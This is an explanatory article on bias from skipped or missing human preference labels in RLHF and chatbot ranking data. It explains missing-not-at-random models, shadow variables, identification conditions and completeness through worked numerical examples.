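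This is some of the better evidence that people decline to choose when their own preference is weak. The estimates come from the same survey, so this is not a test on new data, and a version of Davidson's model that gave each student a separate reward gap might fit equally well. Still, the result shows that the average reward gap for a pair poorly predicts how many people will decline to choose. An RLHF developer who sees an even split can't tell from the split alone whether annotators are indifferent or have opposing preferences.

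### Votes that reject both responses

"Both are bad" votes have a different cause. Chen, Zheng and Zhu use a model in which a voter casts one when the better response falls below the voter's standard. To test whether that standard changes, they followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions stayed fixed.

For the same pair of chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Comparing voters only with their own earlier votes gave a similar increase, and changes in the prompts or the website did not explain it. The share of ties stayed flat. People who would once have picked a winner were now rejecting both responses, apparently because better chatbots had raised their expectations.

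Between January and August 2024, the share of votes on a given pair of chatbots that picked a winner fell by about 14 percentage points. The stronger chatbot's share of those votes stayed at about 66.5%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.9 to 1.9 points. It would have risen sharply if most of the lost votes had been for the weaker chatbot. The interval limits any shift in the odds between the two chatbots to about 9%.

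So these votes were close to missing at random for the purpose of ranking chatbots. But the interval is too wide to rule out a threshold on strength of preference. Under the Rao–Kupper model with a true gap of 0.5, the stronger side's share would rise only from 65.8% to 67.4% as the share of people who don't choose goes from 30% to 44%. Errors could also cancel out in the ranking. If voters avoided endorsing rude responses, and strong and weak chatbots were equally rude, the ranking would stay the same, but a reward model would learn the wrong weight on rudeness.

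### Refusing to answer

Some answers are missing by accident. In the university survey, 91 students overlooked the comparison between Paris and Milan, presumably for reasons unrelated to their opinion of either city. *Missing observations in paired comparison data* (Dittrich, Francis and colleagues, 2012) presents a way to check whether missing answers are connected to what people would have said.

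Their method combines a Bradley–Terry model for the answers with a second model for whether each answer is missing. Dittrich and Hatzinger (2011), in *Paired Comparison Preference Models*, give the second model for a comparison between items j and k as

log-odds of a missing answer = αⱼ + αₖ + y(βⱼ + βₖ),

where y is 1 if the person would choose j and −1 if the person would choose k. The α terms let people skip some items more than others. If every β is zero, the chance of a missing answer does not depend on the answer. When an answer is missing, the method adds up the probabilities of both possible answers, and then it fits the two models together.

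The method can't estimate a separate α and β for every comparison because, as with populations A and B, the data do not determine that many parameters. It instead assumes that each item has the same α and β in every comparison, and its conclusions depend on that assumption.

Dittrich and colleagues applied the method to a survey in which people compared five qualities of a good teacher. They found little evidence that answers were missing not at random.

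A survey on a more sensitive subject gave the opposite result. In 2010, 98 students at the Vienna University of Economics compared four hostile statements about the consequences of migration, such as that foreigners increase crime or threaten the local culture. Students could answer "cannot say" if they were undecided, or "refuse to say" if they did not want to answer. Of the 588 possible answers, 124 were "cannot say" and 85 were refusals. Dittrich and Hatzinger counted only the refusals as missing.

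Adding the four β terms reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 1,018.5 to 978.7. If refusals were unrelated to the answers, an improvement that large would occur about five times in 100 million. The estimated odds of refusing differed by a factor of 5 for one pair of statements and 25 for another, depending on which statement the student would have chosen. Allowing for this raised the estimated standing of two statements and lowered that of the other two.

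The surveys differ as one would expect if people avoid awkward verdicts, since few people are embarrassed to say that a teacher should be well organised. But there are only two surveys, and listing the statements in a different order can change the migration model, because the formula adds βⱼ and βₖ while y depends on which item comes first. The exact factors of 5 and 25 are therefore less reliable than the general finding that refusals depended on the answers.

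The teaching result is also weaker than it sounds. Cattelan warns that distinguishing answers missing completely at random from answers missing not at random may take a very large number of observations. A modest survey could easily miss a moderate dependence, so finding "little evidence" of one doesn't rule it out.

Developers could not run this method on RLHF data without changing it. The software that Cattelan reviews handles at most six items, or five with a "no preference" option, and it requires the same items to appear in many comparisons. Prompts almost never repeat in Chatbot Arena. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that, among well-sampled pairs of chatbots, more than 99.9% of the combinations of a prompt and a chatbot pair occurred only once. A developer would have to describe responses by shared features, such as length or rudeness, and model the chance of a skip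 using those features.

### What recent evaluation methods assume

Current methods for ranking chatbots mostly assume that a person's preference doesn't itself affect whether they label a comparison, and some state this assumption openly. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, assume that labels are missing at random given the prompt and the pair of models. Their method predicts how people would vote, then corrects the predictions with the recorded votes, giving more weight to votes on comparisons that people rarely labelled.

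The correction works only if the recorded votes represent the missing ones. In population B, opinion is evenly split, but 70% of the recorded labels favour the first response. If the initial prediction is 60%, the correction moves it to 70%, further from the true 50%. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that debiasing can't remove this kind of error and suggest calculating a range of possible scores instead.

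The assumption is easier to defend in the paper's application to Chatbot Arena, which treats "tie" and "both bad" as recorded outcomes. Most missing labels there are for comparisons the website never showed anyone, and the website chooses which models to show without knowing how the visitor will vote. This defense doesn't cover annotators who skip a pair after reading it, since their preference may affect whether they skip.

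*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards ties and describes this as a best case, because each decisive vote gives the most information about which model is better. To detect a preference in 90% of attempts, at the usual 5% significance level, it gives the approximate number of decisive votes as

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance between the win rate and 50%. A win rate of 56% requires 731 decisive votes. If 21% of voters declare a tie, the developer has to collect about 926 votes in total. Dropping ties also makes the margins look larger. In the Arena data, the margin that a tenth of the pairs fell below was 0.133 without ties, but 0.105 with each tie counted as half a vote for each side.

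It is a best case only for precision. The recorded margin in population B is 0.2, so by this formula 66 answers would usually be enough to find a preference where none exists.

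## How a shadow variable recovers missing labels

A shadow variable is recorded even for people who skipped and predicts their labels, so it might reveal their preferences, whereas more votes from population B would not. The standard example of a shadow variable comes from a study of children's mental health.

### The teacher's missing report

Researchers in Connecticut looked for psychiatric problems in schoolchildren using a checklist with separate versions for parents and teachers. The label of interest, Y, is 1 if the teacher's report put the child in the borderline or clinical range and 0 if it was normal. According to *DNA-SE* (2024), which reanalyses the data, the teacher's report was missing for 1,061 of the 2,486 children, or 42.7%.

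Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, repeat a warning from earlier analysts that a teacher's opinion of a child may affect whether the teacher returns the form, even among children with the same physical health and kind of household. The 1,425 available reports would then not be representative of the missing ones.

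The parents' reports were complete. A parent's report should predict the teacher's, since both describe the same child. Once we know what the teacher thinks, the parent's report probably has little to do with whether the teacher replies. If parents reported problems more often among the children with no teacher's report, the missing teachers' reports would probably have been worse than average. An analyst can estimate how much worse by using the 1,425 children with both reports to measure how closely parents and teachers usually agree.

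This reasoning could fail if, for example, a worried parent pressed the teacher to return the form, because the parent's report would then directly affect whether the teacher replies.

### Relevance and exclusion

A shadow variable Z has a known value for every comparison, including the skipped ones, and satisfies two conditions.

- Relevance: given X, Z predicts the label. P(Y = 1 | X, Z) changes with Z.
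- Exclusion: given X and the label, Z says nothing more about whether the label is missing. P(R = 1 | X, Y, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Y).

Exclusion requires only that Z be unrelated to skipping among people with the same X and the same preference. It puts no limit on how strongly skipping depends on the label, and it allows Z to be related to skipping overall. For example, if people who prefer the first response skip more often, and Z tends to be 1 for those people, then skips will be more common where Z = 1.

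Both conditions depend on the choice of X. If X is the full text of the pair, a score that a program computes from the text cannot be relevant, because X already determines it. If X is only the topic, the score may predict the label, but exclusion fails if the score also reflects something else in the text that makes people skip, such as length.

A shadow variable is often a rougher measurement of the missing quantity. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, describe it as a proxy or a mismeasured version of the outcome. For example, Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng use a Chinese survey in which some homeowners didn't know their home's current value. Most of them remembered the original price, which predicts the current one. Miao and colleagues argue that the original price is unlikely to affect whether owners know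 the current value, given that value and the home's location. But people who paid a lot for a home may watch the market more closely.

A shadow variable can also be a cause of the outcome. *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection* (d'Haultfoeuille, 2008) considers a survey that asks people whether they took drugs in the past month. Drug users may be less willing to answer. Local drug prices affect how many people use drugs, but they probably don't affect anyone's willingness to answer, so they could serve as a shadow variable.

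### How it differs from a covariate and an instrument

An analyst can use an additional variable in at least three ways, each with its own assumption.

| Use of the variable | Assumption, given X |
|---|---|
| Ordinary covariate | Among comparisons with the same value of the variable, skips do not depend on the label |
| Instrumental variable | The variable affects skips but is unrelated to the label |
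| Shadow variable | The variable predicts the label and, among comparisons with the same label, is unrelated to skips |

Using Z as an ordinary covariate means adding it to X and assuming the labels are missing at random, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z). The exclusion condition instead keeps Y and drops Z, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Y). In the Connecticut study, treating the parent's report as a covariate means assuming that, among children whose parents gave the same report, the teacher's opinion doesn't affect whether she replies. This is hard to believe if teachers' opinions were the reason for concern about missing replies.

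Economists use instrumental variables more often than shadow variables. For preference labels, a developer could create an instrumental variable by offering a random half of the annotators a bonus for each answer. The bonus makes people answer more often, but it is unrelated to which response they prefer because the developer assigns it at random.

Instruments usually narrow the range of possible answers without identifying a single one. Suppose that without the bonus, 42% of annotators choose the first response, 18% choose the second and 40% skip, as in populations A and B. With the bonus, the figures are 54%, 36% and 10%. The 10% who still skip could all prefer the first response or all prefer the second, so the true share who prefer the first is between 54% and 64%. Without the bonus, the range was 42% to 82%.

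d'Haultfoeuille gives another reason to look beyond instruments. When the outcome itself drives the decision to respond, it may be difficult to find anything that affects the response without also being related to the outcome. A shadow variable is easier to look for in that situation because it is supposed to be related to the outcome.

### Where the idea came from

The term "shadow variable" comes from survey weighting. Survey statisticians often weight respondents so that their weighted totals match known totals for the whole sample, such as the number of men and women. Kott and Liao, in *Calibration Weighting for Nonresponse that is Not Missing at Random*, credit Jean-Claude Deville with showing in 2000 that the weights can depend on the survey answer itself, even though nonrespondents never gave one. The totals to match must then come from other variables. Kott and Liao use "shadow variable"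 for a variable that supplies a total but does not enter the formula for the weights.

Tang, Little and Raghunathan (2003) showed in *Analysis of multivariate missing data with nonignorable nonresponse* that an analyst can estimate a regression from complete cases without specifying how the chance of a response depends on the outcome. The method needs the distribution of the covariates in the whole population, which the analyst can estimate because the covariates are never missing. D'Haultfoeuille (2010) then gave general conditions under which a shadow variable determines the full distribution of the outcome, again without a formula for the chance of a response.

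Wang, Shao and Kim (2014), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach for Identification and Estimation with Nonignorable Nonresponse*, assumed a formula for the chance of a response but left the distribution of the outcome and covariates open. They applied their method to a Korean survey of work and income. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) developed estimators that still work if one of two parts of the model is wrong, as long as a third part, which links the outcome to the chance of a response, is right.

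The term "instrument" can be confusing here. Wang, Shao and Kim call their variable a "nonresponse instrument", and d'Haultfoeuille also uses "instrument", but both mean a variable that satisfies exclusion as defined above. Kott and Liao avoid the term "instrumental variable" to prevent this confusion. Readers can tell which kind of variable a paper means by checking whether it assumes the variable is unrelated to the outcome or unrelated to the response given the outcome.

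*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) applies shadow variables to reinforcement learning records in which some rewards are missing because of what they would have been. It uses the state that follows an action as the shadow variable for that action's missing reward. The missing data are rewards for single actions, though, rather than people's choices between two responses.

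### Five unknowns and five equations

The case of a binary label and a binary shadow variable is simple enough to prove in full. With X fixed, each comparison has a value of Z, a label and a response indicator, giving eight possible combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so there are seven unknowns.

The records show what proportion of all comparisons were answered with each of the four combinations of Z and Y, and what proportion were skipped with each value of Z. These six proportions also add up to 1, so the records determine only five independent numbers.

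The exclusion assumption reduces the unknowns to five. Three describe the joint distribution of Z and Y in the whole population, and the other two are the response probabilities π(1) and π(0), which no longer depend on Z.

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a single solution, because one equation might repeat another. To check this, let q(z, y) be the proportion of all comparisons that annotators answered and that have Z = z and Y = y. Let s(z) be the proportion that annotators skipped and that have Z = z. Define the skip odds for each label as

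a = (1 − π(1)) / π(1) and b = (1 − π(0)) / π(0).

For every answered comparison with Y = 1 there are a skipped ones, and exclusion makes this ratio the same for both values of Z. The same holds for b when Y = 0. Adding up the skipped comparisons for each value of Z gives

s(1) = a q(1, 1) + b q(1, 0)

s(0) = a q(0, 1) + b q(0, 0).

Everything here except a and b is in the records. Two linear equations like these have exactly one solution if

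q(1, 1) q(0, 0) − q(1, 0) q(0, 1)

is not zero. By exclusion, each q(z, y) equals P(Z = z, Y = y) times π(y), so this expression equals

π(1) π(0) [ P(Z=1, Y=1) P(Z=0, Y=0) − P(Z=1, Y=0) P(Z=0, Y=1) ].

The bracket is zero only if Z and Y are independent, which relevance rules out. The two response probabilities must also be above zero. If nobody who prefers the first response ever answers, for example, no answered comparisons show how Z behaves for those people. When both conditions hold, a and b have unique values, and multiplying the answered comparisons by them gives the labels of the skipped ones.

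Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng credit this theorem to a 2003 paper by Ma, Geng and Hu. The theorem extends to a label with more than two values only if Z has at least as many values as the label. This requirement is part of a stronger condition called completeness, which *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains.

### A thousand comparisons of two jokes

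In an invented example, a thousand annotators see the same two jokes, one cruel and one mild, so X, the full text, is constant. Y is 1 if the annotator finds the cruel joke funnier. When they signed up, every annotator filled in a confidential questionnaire that asked whether they enjoy dark humour. Z is 1 for those who said yes and 0 for the rest.

| | Prefers the cruel joke | Prefers the mild joke | Skipped |
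|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys dark humour (Z = 1) | 160 | 120 | 270 |
| Does not (Z = 0) | 40 | 280 | 130 |

Suppose exclusion holds. Among people who prefer the same joke, those who enjoy dark humour skip as often as those who don't. The equations, in numbers of people, are

160a + 120b = 270

40a + 280b = 130.

The solution is a = 1.5 and b = 0.25. Among the people who skipped, therefore, 1.5 × 200 = 300 prefer the cruel joke and 0.25 × 400 = 100 prefer the mild one. Adding the 200 and 400 who answered gives 500 people for each joke, so P(Y = 1) = 0.50. The response probability is 40% for people who prefer the cruel joke and 80% for people who prefer the mild one.

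The other two ways of handling the same records give lower figures.

| Method | Share preferring the cruel joke | Reward gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| Z as an ordinary covariate | 0.37 | −0.53 |
| Z as a shadow variable | 0.50 | 0 |

Complete-case analysis simply takes 200 out of 600. Its reward gap is off by log 2, as in the earlier joke example.

The covariate method first calculates the share of people who prefer the cruel joke for each questionnaire answer. The share is 160 out of 280, or 57%, for people who enjoy dark humour, and 40 out of 320, or 12.5%, for the rest. The method then applies these shares to all 550 people in the first group and all 450 in the second, which gives an estimate of 371 out of 1,000. This corrects for the fact that fans of dark humour skip more often. But within each group, people who prefer the cruel joke are still more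 likely to skip, so both shares are below the true values of 73% and 22%.

A survey statistician would reach the shadow estimate by weighting the votes. Each vote for the cruel joke counts for 2.5 people, the person who voted plus 1.5 who skipped, and each vote for the mild joke counts for 1.25. The weighted votes then represent 550 people who enjoy dark humour and 450 who don't, matching the full group of annotators. d'Haultfoeuille's formula for a binary outcome and a binary shadow variable gives the same two weights.

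### The shadow variable as a noisy test

The questionnaire works like a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Epidemiologists can estimate how common a disease is from an inaccurate test if they know how often the test is positive in people with the disease and in people without it. Here the "disease" is a preference for the cruel joke, and a person tests positive by saying they enjoy dark humour.

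The error rates come from the people who answered. Of these, 160 of the 200 who prefer the cruel joke enjoy dark humour (80%), as do 120 of the 400 who prefer the mild joke (30%). Under the exclusion condition, these rates are the same among people who skipped.

In the full group, 55% enjoy dark humour. If everyone preferred the cruel joke, the figure would be 80%, and if nobody did, it would be 30%. Since 55% is halfway between, half of the group must prefer the cruel joke:

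P(Y = 1) = (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.50.

The covariate method uses the same table in the other direction. It calculates the share of dark-humour fans who prefer the cruel joke among people who answered, and assumes that the share is the same among people who skipped. A doctor would make a similar mistake by calculating how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill in a clinic where few patients are ill, then using that figure in a hospital where most are. Even if the test's error rates are the same in both places, a patient who tests positive is more likely to be ill in the hospital.

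*Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (Li, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) gives a version of the correction that fills in a number for each missing outcome. In this example the number is (Z − 0.30) / 0.50, which is 1.4 for a fan of dark humour and −0.6 for anyone else. Neither is a possible label, but the numbers for the 400 people who skipped add up to 270 × 1.4 − 130 × 0.6 = 300, which is the correct number who prefer the cruel joke. A shadow variable can therefore recover the total for a group without revealing which label each member would have given.

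The formula also shows why the strength of Z's relevance matters. The denominator is the difference between the two rates, here 0.50, so an error of one percentage point in the 55% changes the estimate by two points. If the rates were 55% and 45%, the same error would change it by ten. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, observes that researchers have mostly treated relevance as either present or absent, though its strength varies greatly in practice. Any relevance above zero is enough for the proof, but a developer with a weak shadow variable and a few thousand comparisons may get a very imprecise estimate.

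### Exclusion cannot be checked from the counts

The estimate of 0.50 depends on exclusion, but the table is equally consistent with skips that depend on Z alone. For example, fans of dark humour might find the task boring and skip 49% of the time, while everyone else skips 29%, regardless of which joke they prefer.

| People who skipped | If skips depend only on the preferred joke | If skips depend only on the questionnaire answer |
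|---|---|---|
| Enjoy dark humour, prefer the cruel joke | 240 | 154 |
| Enjoy dark humour, prefer the mild joke | 30 | 116 |
| Do not, prefer the cruel joke | 60 | 16 |
| Do not, prefer the mild joke | 70 | 114 |
| True share preferring the cruel joke | 50% | 37% |

In both cases, 270 of the people who skipped enjoy dark humour and 130 don't. The developer sees only these two totals, so more data of this kind would not help distinguish the cases.

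If skips depend only on the questionnaire answer, the covariate method is right and the shadow estimate is 13 percentage points too high. Complete-case analysis is then only 4 points too low, so the developer would have gotten a more accurate estimate by ignoring the skips. Based on the counts alone, the true share who prefer the cruel joke could be anywhere from 20%, if everyone who skipped prefers the mild one, to 60%, if they all prefer the cruel one. The shadow estimate is closer to the truth than complete-case analysis only if the true share is above about 42%.

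Some data can contradict exclusion. Fans of dark humour make up 80% of the people who prefer the cruel joke and 30% of those who prefer the mild one, so under exclusion their share among people who skipped must lie between those figures. The table's share, 67.5%, does. If 350 of the 400 people who skipped were fans (87.5%), the equations would give b = −0.15, which is impossible because the number of people who skipped can't be negative. d'Haultfoeuille proved that the data can reject exclusion only when the equations have no solution with response probabilities above 0 and no higher than 1. For a binary label, a shadow variable with three values gives a stricter check, because the two skip odds must then satisfy three equations.

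This is still an advantage over the assumption that labels are missing at random, which the records can never contradict. But a developer can't take a valid solution as evidence for exclusion, because the table has one even when boredom is the true explanation and exclusion is false.

The case for exclusion therefore has to come from knowledge of how people decide to skip. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly say of missing rewards, in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, that analysts must use context and subject knowledge to decide whether the missingness depends on the missing values. For the jokes, a developer could ask whether annotators were bored, or persuade some of those who skipped to answer.

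Sometimes this knowledge rules out every candidate. In credit scoring, a lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. Bücker reanalysed a credit scoring study and found no usable shadow variable. Income, for instance, may predict repayment, but a lender will then use it to decide whom to accept, so income affects acceptance directly. The same problem would arise in RLHF if annotators used a quality score on their screen to decide which pairs to judge.

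Researchers have also chosen different shadow variables for the Connecticut data. *DNA-SE* uses the parent's report, on the grounds that it is unlikely to affect whether the teacher replies. *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism* (2019) gives the presence of a father figure in the home as an example, because an earlier analysis found no sign that it affected whether a report was missing. That analysis assumed a particular formula for the chance of a missing report, so its finding may not hold if the formula is wrong. *A goodness-of-fit test for the logistic propensity score model* (2026) tested a formula of this kind on the same children and found no evidence against it. But with 1,061 reports missing, a formula can fit the available data well and still be wrong about why teachers did not reply.

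## Graded labels and unrecorded strength of preference

When the label is yes or no, a binary shadow variable is enough to recover the preferences of people who skipped. But annotators often give finer answers, such as "slightly better" or "about the same", and the shadow variable must then distinguish more label values. Strength of preference causes a worse problem when the developer doesn't record it, because it may be the reason people skip.

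### How many values Z needs

In an invented example, a thousand annotators compare a short answer, A, with a long one, B. They can also say that the two are about the same. Z is 1 for annotators who said at sign-up that they like brief answers. The example assumes that exclusion holds.

| | Prefers A | About the same | Prefers B | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes brief answers (Z = 1) | 160 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
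| Does not (Z = 0) | 40 | 50 | 240 | 200 |

As before, q(z, y) counts the answered comparisons and s(z) the skipped ones. Let a(y) be the skip odds for label y. For each value of Z,

s(z) = Σ_y a(y) q(z, y).

This gives two equations for three unknown skip odds. At least two very different groups of people would produce the same records.

| Whole group of annotators | Prefers A | About the same | Prefers B |
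|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone who skipped is undecided | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| If those who skipped are split evenly between A and B | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Among the people who answered, 80% of those who prefer A like brief answers, compared with 50% of the undecided and 20% of those who prefer B. One supporter of A and one supporter of B therefore include, on average, one person who likes brief answers, as do two undecided people. The developer can't tell whether the people who skipped had no preference or opposing preferences.

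The answered comparisons can be arranged in a table with a row for each value of Z and a column for each value of the label. The equations have a single solution only if no column is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. In matrix terms, the table must have full column rank. A five-point label has five columns, so Z needs at least five values.

The general form of this requirement is called completeness. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each label value. Completeness means that if

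E[ h(Y) | Z = z, R = 1 ] = 0 for every z,

then h(y) must be 0 for every y. The connection with the equations is that the difference between any two solutions for the skip odds is such a function h. If only h = 0 is possible, the solutions are the same. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* proves that completeness and the rank condition are equivalent for labels with a finite number of values. Beppu and Morikawa (2023), in *Verifiable identification condition for nonignorable nonresponse data with categorical instrumental variables*, proved that when both Z and the label are categorical, exclusion identifies the full distribution if and only if completeness holds.

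The values must also help distinguish the groups, so having enough of them is not sufficient. Suppose the sign-up question had a third option, "it depends". If people in all three groups chose it equally often, the undecided would still look like an even mix of the two sides. The option would help only if the undecided chose it more or less often than an even mix of the two sides would.

A developer could also combine several shadow variables. Two binary variables that each satisfy exclusion give four equations, but only three are independent, because each variable's pair of equations adds up to the same total number of skips. Three equations can be enough for a three-valued label, but not for a five-point one.

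Unlike exclusion, completeness can be checked by a developer. *Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding from Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2023) notes that it involves only the distribution of recorded outcomes. In a finite sample, though, random variation will almost always make the columns slightly different, even if they are redundant in the population, so the developer has to test whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

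### An average can be recoverable when the shares are not

If a preference for A counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a preference for B as 0, the average score is 0.45 in both versions of the example, whether 20% or 40% of annotators prefer A. According to Li and colleagues, a developer can recover an average score if some function of Z averages to each label's score among the answered comparisons with that label. Here the function is (Z − 0.2) / 0.6, which averages 1 for people who prefer A, ½ for the undecided and 0 for people who prefer B.

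This works because the three percentages, 80%, 50% and 20%, are evenly spaced. If 60% of the undecided liked brief answers, the score would depend on who had skipped. So, depending on the percentages, a developer who wants only the half-point score that chatbot rankings often use may need less from Z than one who wants to know how many people are undecided.

### The ratio condition

Miao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition that covers any type of label. Consider two candidate explanations of the same records. Each consists of a distribution of labels for each value of Z, P(y | z), and a response probability for each label, π(y). The records show how often annotators with Z = z answered with label y, which is the product P(y | z) π(y). Two candidates therefore fit the records equally well when their products are equal everywhere, or equivalently when

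P₁(y | z) / P₂(y | z) = π₂(y) / π₁(y) for every y and z.

A shadow variable identifies the full distribution if and only if no two different candidates satisfy this equation.

In the example, two candidates do. In candidate 1, everyone who skipped is undecided, and in candidate 2, they are split. The ratio on the left is 0.5 for a preference for A, 5 for a tie and 0.6 for a preference for B, whichever value Z takes. The response probabilities give the same three ratios. For instance, everyone who prefers A answers under candidate 1, but only half do under candidate 2, a ratio of 0.5.

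The right-hand side of the equation does not depend on z. If the left-hand side changes with z for every pair of different label distributions that the developer considers possible, the developer can tell these distributions apart without a formula for how skipping depends on the label.

### Labels on a continuous scale

Some interfaces let people rate responses on a slider. If Y is a continuous score for how much better A is than B, no finite set of values for Z can satisfy completeness, so the developer needs a continuous Z or further assumptions about the labels. Miao and colleagues show that a shadow variable identifies models of the form

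Y = μ(Z) + σ(Z) ε,

where Z is continuous and ε is noise independent of Z. The functions μ and σ can take almost any shape. The noise distribution must satisfy a technical condition, which the normal distribution and Student's t-distribution both meet.

The simplest case shows why this works. Suppose Y is normally distributed with mean c + dz and variance v, and a rival candidate has mean c′ + d′z and variance v′. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities contains a term in yz, with coefficient d/v − d′/v′, and a term in z², with coefficient −d²/(2v) + d′²/(2v′). Both coefficients must be zero if the ratio does not depend on z. Since Z is relevant, d is not zero, so dividing one condition by the other gives d = d′ and then v = v′. The coefficient of the remaining term in z must also be zero, which gives c = c′, so the two candidates are the same.

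If Z is binary, the argument fails because z² = z when z is 0 or 1, so the terms in z and z² merge and one condition disappears. Beppu and Morikawa use the same fact in a counterexample. If recorded scores are normal with mean z and variance 1, then 1 + Y − Y² has mean z − z², which is zero for both values of Z, so completeness fails. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen report that a binary shadow variable is not enough for a continuous outcome in general.

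Beppu and Morikawa offer a way to use a binary Z. The chance of a response must follow a known formula and either only rise or only fall as the outcome increases. Switching Z from 0 to 1 must also shift the recorded outcomes consistently towards higher or lower values. A logistic formula for the response and normal outcomes with equal variances would meet these conditions.

Such a formula suits annotators who avoid endorsing one side, but not annotators who skip close comparisons, because they answer most often at both ends of the scale and least often in the middle. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* cites evidence of this pattern in product reviews, which people with extreme opinions are more likely to write.

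### When the developer records only the side

Now suppose annotators skip when their preference is weak, and the developer records only which side they chose. Let U be the felt strength, positive for A and negative for B, and let ρ(|U|) be the chance that someone with that strength answers. Z has no influence of its own on skipping. Among people who prefer A,

P(R = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) = E[ ρ(|U|) | U > 0, Z = z ].

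Exclusion requires this average to be the same for every z. But if supporters of A with Z = 1 tend to prefer it more strongly than other supporters of A, a larger share of them will answer. Z then predicts skipping even after the side is known, so exclusion fails.

Shan, Wang and colleagues (2024) face a similar risk in *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates*, which studies a US health survey with about 36% of the data on drinking missing. They use alcoholic hepatitis as the shadow variable, because doctors diagnose it from laboratory results and not from what patients say about their drinking. But suppose the survey asked only whether people drink, and heavy drinkers were the most reluctant to answer. Among drinkers, those with hepatitis would then be more likely to leave the question blank.

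Holding the full text of the pair fixed doesn't solve the problem for preference labels, because the text doesn't record how strongly each person prefers one response. A developer usually can't infer that strength from how often people choose each response either. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses to a prompt.

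Exclusion could still hold if Z were equally accurate for strong and weak preferences. That seems unlikely for most measures of what someone prefers, given how inconsistent slight preferences were in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### A worked example

Another thousand annotators compare A and B. They answer 90% of the time when their preference is strong and 30% of the time when it is weak. Z again records whether an annotator likes brief answers.

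| | Strongly prefers A | Slightly prefers A | Slightly prefers B | Strongly prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Answered | 360 | 30 | 120 | 90 |
| Share with Z = 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% |

Half of the annotators prefer A. The developer sees only the following counts.

| | Prefers A | Prefers B | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 342 | 57 | 191 |
| Z = 0 | 48 | 153 | 209 |

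Exclusion fails on both sides. Of the people who prefer A, 81% answer if they like brief answers and 60% if they don't. The figures for people who prefer B are 34% and 46%. A developer who assumes exclusion anyway will solve

342a + 57b = 191

48a + 153b = 209,

which gives a = 0.35 and b = 1.26. The estimated number of people who prefer A is 390 × 1.35, or about 526.

| Method | Share preferring A | Reward gap Δ |
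|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0 |
| Complete-case analysis | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Z as an ordinary covariate | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Z as a shadow variable | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The shadow formula removes most of the bias even though its assumption is false. Most supporters of A feel strongly and most supporters of B don't, so 78% of A's supporters answer but only 42% of B's. The formula corrects for much of this difference, but some bias remains because the people who answer have stronger preferences than the rest, which makes the sign-up question look more accurate than it is. Among people who prefer A, 84% like brief answers, but this rises to 88% among those who answered. Among people who prefer B, 34% like brief answers, but this falls to 27% among those who answered.

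Such an improvement is not guaranteed. Under the Rao–Kupper threshold rule, people answer only if their felt strength reaches τ in either direction. Suppose τ = 1, and 700 annotators have Z = 1 and an average felt strength of 1, while 300 have Z = 0 and an average of −1. The skip rate is then 38% in both groups. The shadow formula therefore gives the same skip odds for both sides and reproduces the complete-case estimate of 62%, although the true share is 59%.

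The formula can also make a correct estimate worse. Suppose there are 250 people in each of the four groups, with the same response rates of 90% and 30%. Complete-case analysis gives 50%, which is right. Now let Z be 1 for 90% of those who strongly prefer A, 50% of those who slightly prefer A and 10% of everyone who prefers B. The shadow formula gives 43%. Its skip odds, 0.43 for A and 0.90 for B, are both possible values, so the developer would get no warning.

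### Recording strength as well as side

The developer can partly fix the problem by asking annotators how strong their preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models graded labels as intervals of a continuous scale. Applied to felt strength, this means an annotator says "slightly better" if U falls between two thresholds and "much better" if U lies beyond the higher one. Once Y includes the grade, skipping that depended on strength now depends on the value of Y. In the worked example, 90% of people who strongly prefer A answer whether Z is 1 or 0, so exclusion holds again.

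However, the label now has four values, and a binary Z can't identify four separate skip odds. Finer grades make exclusion more plausible, because people who give the same grade differ less in felt strength, but completeness then requires Z to have more values.

An additional assumption can reduce the number of unknowns. Suppose the chance of answering depends only on strength, not on the side. There are then two skip odds, one for strong preferences and one for slight ones, and the counts give

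333 a(strong) + 66 a(slight) = 191

117 a(strong) + 84 a(slight) = 209.

The solution is a(strong) = 0.11 and a(slight) = 2.33. Each strong vote therefore counts for 1.11 people and each slight vote for 3.33, and the total for A is 360 × 1.11 + 30 × 3.33 = 500, the correct number.

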